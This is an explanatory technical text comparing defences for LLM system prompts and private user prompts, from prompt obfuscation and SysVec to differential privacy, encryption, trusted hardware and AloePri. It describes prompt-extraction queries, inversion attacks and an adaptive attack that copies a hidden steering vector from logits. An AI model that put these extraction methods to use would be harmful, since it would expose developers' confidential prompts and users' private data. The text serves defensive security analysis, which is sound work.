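Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, replace the system prompt with a substitute that makes the model behave the same way but means nothing to a reader. Let s be the real prompt, s′ the substitute, u a sample user message and M the model's output. They look for the s′ that solves

minimise Σᵤ ℓ( M(s, u), M(s′, u) )

where ℓ measures how much the two outputs differ, in both the chosen tokens and their probabilities. The search starts from random tokens and uses 640 sample messages.

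In the first version, the substitute consisted of ordinary tokens and kept some of the original meaning. The substitute for "Reply with a pirate accent" was mostly gibberish but contained "Speak pirate tone". When the researchers penalised readable text, the substitutes worked less well.

The second version adjusts embeddings instead of tokens. Most points in the embedding space do not correspond to any token, so the resulting substitute prompt has no exact translation into text. On a set of general questions, replies from the substitute had a BLEU score of 40 against replies from the real prompt. Two sets of replies from the real prompt scored 37 against each other, and replies without the hidden instructions scored 18. The substitute therefore reproduced the behaviour about as well as the prompt itself.

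Pape and colleagues tried to reverse this second version in three ways:

1. They sent 105 extraction queries to Llama 3.1 8B, with seven different style instructions. With the real prompts, an average of 2.5 to 18 of these queries returned the whole text, depending on the style. With the substitutes, none did.
2. They assumed that the attacker had stolen the substitute and had the model's weights, and replaced each vector with the nearest token. The result resembled the real prompt no more than random tokens did.
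3. They searched for readable text that would make the model behave as it did with the substitute. Adjusting embeddings revealed almost nothing, but a search over tokens produced "Write English in pirate accents" in one case and "southern accent please" in another, each surrounded by gibberish.

Pape and colleagues consider the third attack very unrealistic because the attacker needs the exact substitute. But the search compares outputs, and it uses the tokens nearest the substitute only as a starting point, which was almost random. An attacker with the same open model might therefore do nearly as well using outputs collected from the service. The average scores also understate how much can leak. Cosine similarity to the real prompt rose only from 0.27 for random tokens to 0.34, but the pirate example revealed the whole style instruction.

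### System vectors

*You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025) introduces SysVec, which removes the system prompt from the model's input entirely. It adds a single vector v to the hidden states at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the ordinary hidden state and α sets the strength of the change. To find v, the researchers collect two answers to each sample question, one written with the real prompt and one without it. They then adjust v to make the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely, compared with the unmodified model.

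The SysVec experiments used five prompts from leaked custom GPTs, with 800 questions for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4o rated the similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt from 1 to 10. On Llama 3 8B, SysVec reduced the score of the most effective attack from 8.43 to 3.56. On a similar scale for usefulness, the model scored 7.32 with SysVec, 7.35 with the written prompt and 3.49 with no prompt.

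Training takes about 27 minutes per prompt on one high-end graphics processor. SysVec then saves computing time because the model no longer has to process a long prompt with every question. For long answers, the researchers estimate that these savings make up for the training time after about 700 to 3,200 queries. Changing the prompt requires more training, though starting from the old vector cut the training time by 46% in one test. The provider needs access to the model's internal values, so a company that rents a closed model cannot use SysVec unless the model's owner offers it as a service.

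In Yang and colleagues' independent test, both methods lost more usefulness than in their creators' tests, which suggests that sample questions do not cover everything a real prompt makes a model do. For example, if no sample question leads the tutoring model to apply its rule about hints, the vector may not contain the rule, in which case attackers could not recover it, but only because the tutoring model no longer had it either.

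### What the answers still reveal

In one published example, researchers used an obfuscated prompt to make a model talk like a pirate, then asked it to repeat all the sentences from the chat. The model replied that there were none, but its reply began with "Arrr" and ended with "savvy". An automatic check for the prompt's wording finds no leak in that reply, yet any reader can tell what the hidden instruction was.

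If any obfuscated replacement produces the same answers as the written prompt, an inverter that works from ordinary answers, such as Inv2A, has the same evidence and should make much the same guess. Obfuscation reduces that risk only if it also makes the app follow its instructions less well.

The papers that introduced prompt obfuscation and SysVec report no test against an inverter that reads ordinary answers. The closest test is an adaptive attack on SysVec in *You Can't Steal Nothing*. The attacker has the same Llama-2 model, knows which layer SysVec uses, and can see the service's logits. After 5,000 requests, the attacker trains a copy of the hidden vector to reproduce those logits. The copy scores 6.89 for usefulness, compared with 7.80 for the original, so the attacker has stolen most of the app's behaviour without seeing its prompt.

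Turning the copied vector back into text with the 2023 inverter of Morris and colleagues worked badly, and the recovered prompts had an average usefulness of only 3.35. The researchers attribute this to the inverter, which can write only much shorter texts than the system prompts they used. The newer inverters could do better, so this result is weak evidence that the instructions are safe. The researchers acknowledge that copying the behaviour this way can, in theory, get around any defence if the model follows its prompt well.

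Both methods suit a company that wants to keep its exact wording private. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' PromptKeeper, they do not need to detect leaks, because the model has no prompt text to repeat. But they do little to stop a competitor who wants a working copy.

### Noise with a guarantee

*Differential privacy* limits how much an output can depend on a secret. A randomised system M satisfies it if, for every pair of secrets x and x′ that it is supposed to make hard to distinguish, and every set S of possible outputs,

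P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ S)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much an attacker can learn from the output. Suppose an attacker thinks two secrets are equally likely. With an ε of 1, seeing the output can multiply the odds in favour of one by at most e, or about 2.72, so the attacker can be at most 73% sure. With an ε of 10, the odds can change by a factor of up to about 22,000, which is almost no protection.

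This bound holds for every attacker, including one who knows the algorithm, has unlimited computing power and trains a new inverter. It also covers repeated queries, because the ε values of separate answers add up. A hundred answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 10. More refined calculations can give a lower total, but a service cannot answer unlimited questions about the same secret and keep a useful guarantee.

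A system prompt is hard to protect this way because it is supposed to change the answers. Suppose the tutoring model gives a hint instead of a solution in 99% of its replies with its system prompt, and in 5% without it. A reply without a hint then has a probability of 1% with the prompt and 95% without it. A guarantee that covers whether the prompt contains the rule about hints would need an ε of at least ln(95), or about 4.6, for a single reply. If the company insisted on an ε of 0.1, the rule could raise the share of hints only from 5% to about 5.5%, which would make it almost useless.

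Differential privacy works better when the answer should not depend on any one secret. For example, a clinic might want a model to write a typical case note based on 100 patients' records. The clinic could give each record to a separate copy of the model, have every copy vote for the next token, and add random noise to the vote counts before picking the winner. Changing one patient's record changes at most one vote, so moderate noise can hide the change.

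Long texts are still hard to protect. If the note has 200 tokens and the clinic wants a total ε of 10, simple addition leaves 0.05 for each token. The standard method would then add noise with a typical size of about 40 votes to every count, which would obscure the 100 real votes. The clinic would need many more records or a shorter note. It could not do this with a system prompt, because all the copies have to follow the same instructions.

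Differentially private noise can be Gaussian, like the noise that services add to logprobs or embeddings, but its size is set by ε and a limit on how much the secret can change the output. The embedding noise that the DAEI attack removed had a standard deviation of 0.01. If each embedding has a length of 1, two of them can be up to 2 apart. For an ε of 1, the usual formula then gives a standard deviation of nearly 10, even with the small allowance (1 in 100,000) that Gaussian noise needs because it cannot satisfy the strict definition of differential privacy. Noise that large would make the embeddings useless for search.

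Some systems therefore use *metric differential privacy*, in which the bound gets weaker as the distance between two texts increases. It might make "aspirin" hard to distinguish from "ibuprofen" but leave both easy to distinguish from "mortgage". Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, tested several earlier defences that alter the tokens or embeddings a user sends, including some based on differential privacy. They report that these defences reduced accuracy by more than 30%, while inversion attacks still recovered over half the tokens. To judge a proof of differential privacy, readers therefore need to know the value of ε and which secrets the proof covers.

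### Computing on encrypted prompts

A patient who uses a cloud model needs protection from the server, not from other users. With *homomorphic encryption*, the patient's device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the device can decrypt the result. For example, the server could add an encrypted 3 to an encrypted 4 and return an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers.

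The security proof relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. It does not depend on tests of particular inverters, so a better-trained inverter would not weaken it. The server may still learn roughly how long the text is and when the patient sends it.

The main obstacle is speed. Lin and colleagues cite BumbleBee, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with *secret sharing*, in which two parties each hold a random-looking part of every number. BumbleBee takes about eight minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so a 500-token reply would take almost three days.

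### Trusted hardware

Another option is to let the server process readable text only inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to inspect. Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks a statement, signed by the hardware, about the software running in that environment. The device then encrypts the prompt so that only the environment can read it.

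This protection is much faster than computing on encrypted numbers. Lin and colleagues cite PipeLLM, which reduces throughput by less than 20% for models with 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. But the protection must be built into the graphics processors, and many data centres still use older ones without it.

The protection depends on the manufacturer and the design of the chip, and researchers have broken several designs. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, used a flaw in Intel processors to read data from their protected environments. In 2025, TEE.fail extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD systems using a device attached to the server's memory. Physical attacks are a particular concern here because the operator whom the user distrusts has the machine.

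### Covariant obfuscation

In March 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed AloePri, which disguises both the prompt and the model's weights in ways that nearly cancel out. Suppose a layer multiplies a private number, 3, by a weight of 4. The client multiplies the 3 by 5 and divides the 4 by 5, then sends the server 15 and 0.8. The server calculates 15 × 0.8 = 12, the right answer, without receiving the 3.

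This simple version would fail if the original weight were public. The server could divide 4 by 0.8, find the secret factor of 5, and recover the private number. AloePri therefore uses several kinds of disguise:

1. The client secretly shuffles the vocabulary, so that the number for "aspirin" might now stand for "window".
2. It rearranges the model's embeddings and output layer to match.
3. It transforms the weights throughout the model with secret matrices and adds Gaussian noise, so that the server cannot undo the shuffle by comparing the weights with the public ones.
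4. It sends the disguised model to the server once. After that, it only has to translate each prompt and reply with the secret shuffle.

Lin and colleagues tested AloePri on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, the model ran at about the same speed as without protection, and the attacks they tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. The attackers they considered include a server that knows the method, trains an inverter or counts how often each token appears.

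The shuffle always replaces a given token with the same substitute, like a simple substitution cipher, so counting tokens is a natural attack. A hospital that sends thousands of notes gives the server plenty of text to analyse. Recovering even 5% of a 1,000-token note would reveal 50 tokens, which could include a diagnosis. Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on the leakage using a form of metric differential privacy, which is a weaker kind of guarantee than encryption gives. The attack results come from the designers' own tests.

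The client needs the model's weights to disguise them, which rules out most closed models. The server must also hold a separate copy of the weights for each secret shuffle, so clients who keep their secrets from each other cannot share a copy.

### Matching the protection to the attacker

Encryption, trusted hardware and covariant obfuscation all protect the prompt while the server processes it, but the user still receives a readable answer. If that answer names the patient's drug, anyone who reads it learns the drug, and if the patient posts it online, anyone can run an inverter on it. A company that runs its tutoring service on encrypted hardware has the same problem, because its customers can run an inverter on the tutor's answers.

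In the table, "ordinary answers" includes any logprobs that come with them, and "the server" means an operator who can inspect the computation.

| Protection | Against extraction queries | Against inversion of ordinary answers | Against the server | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping secrets out of the prompt | Protects whatever the developer removed | Protects whatever the developer removed | Only if the server cannot reach the secrets elsewhere | Separate software for keys and permissions | The secret is not there to leak |
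| Prompt obfuscation | Hides the wording | Little protection expected | Weak; the server has the substitute, and a search recovered fragments | A new optimisation for each prompt | Tested |
| SysVec | Hides most of the wording | Little protection expected; an attacker with logits copied most of the behaviour | Not designed for this | About 27 minutes of training per prompt | Tested |
| Differential privacy for the output | Limits what all the answers reveal, if ε is small | The same limit | None, if the server adds the noise | Less useful answers and a limit on queries | Proved for a stated ε |
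| Homomorphic encryption | None | None | Hides the text, but not its approximate length or timing | About eight minutes per token in BumbleBee, which also uses secret sharing | Proved under mathematical assumptions |
| Trusted hardware | None | None | Hides the text unless someone breaks the hardware | Less than 20% of throughput in PipeLLM, plus suitable processors | Depends on the chip; known attacks exist |
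| Covariant obfuscation (AloePri) | None | None | Hides most tokens | Up to 3.5% of accuracy, and a separate copy of the model | A proved bound, plus the designers' tests |
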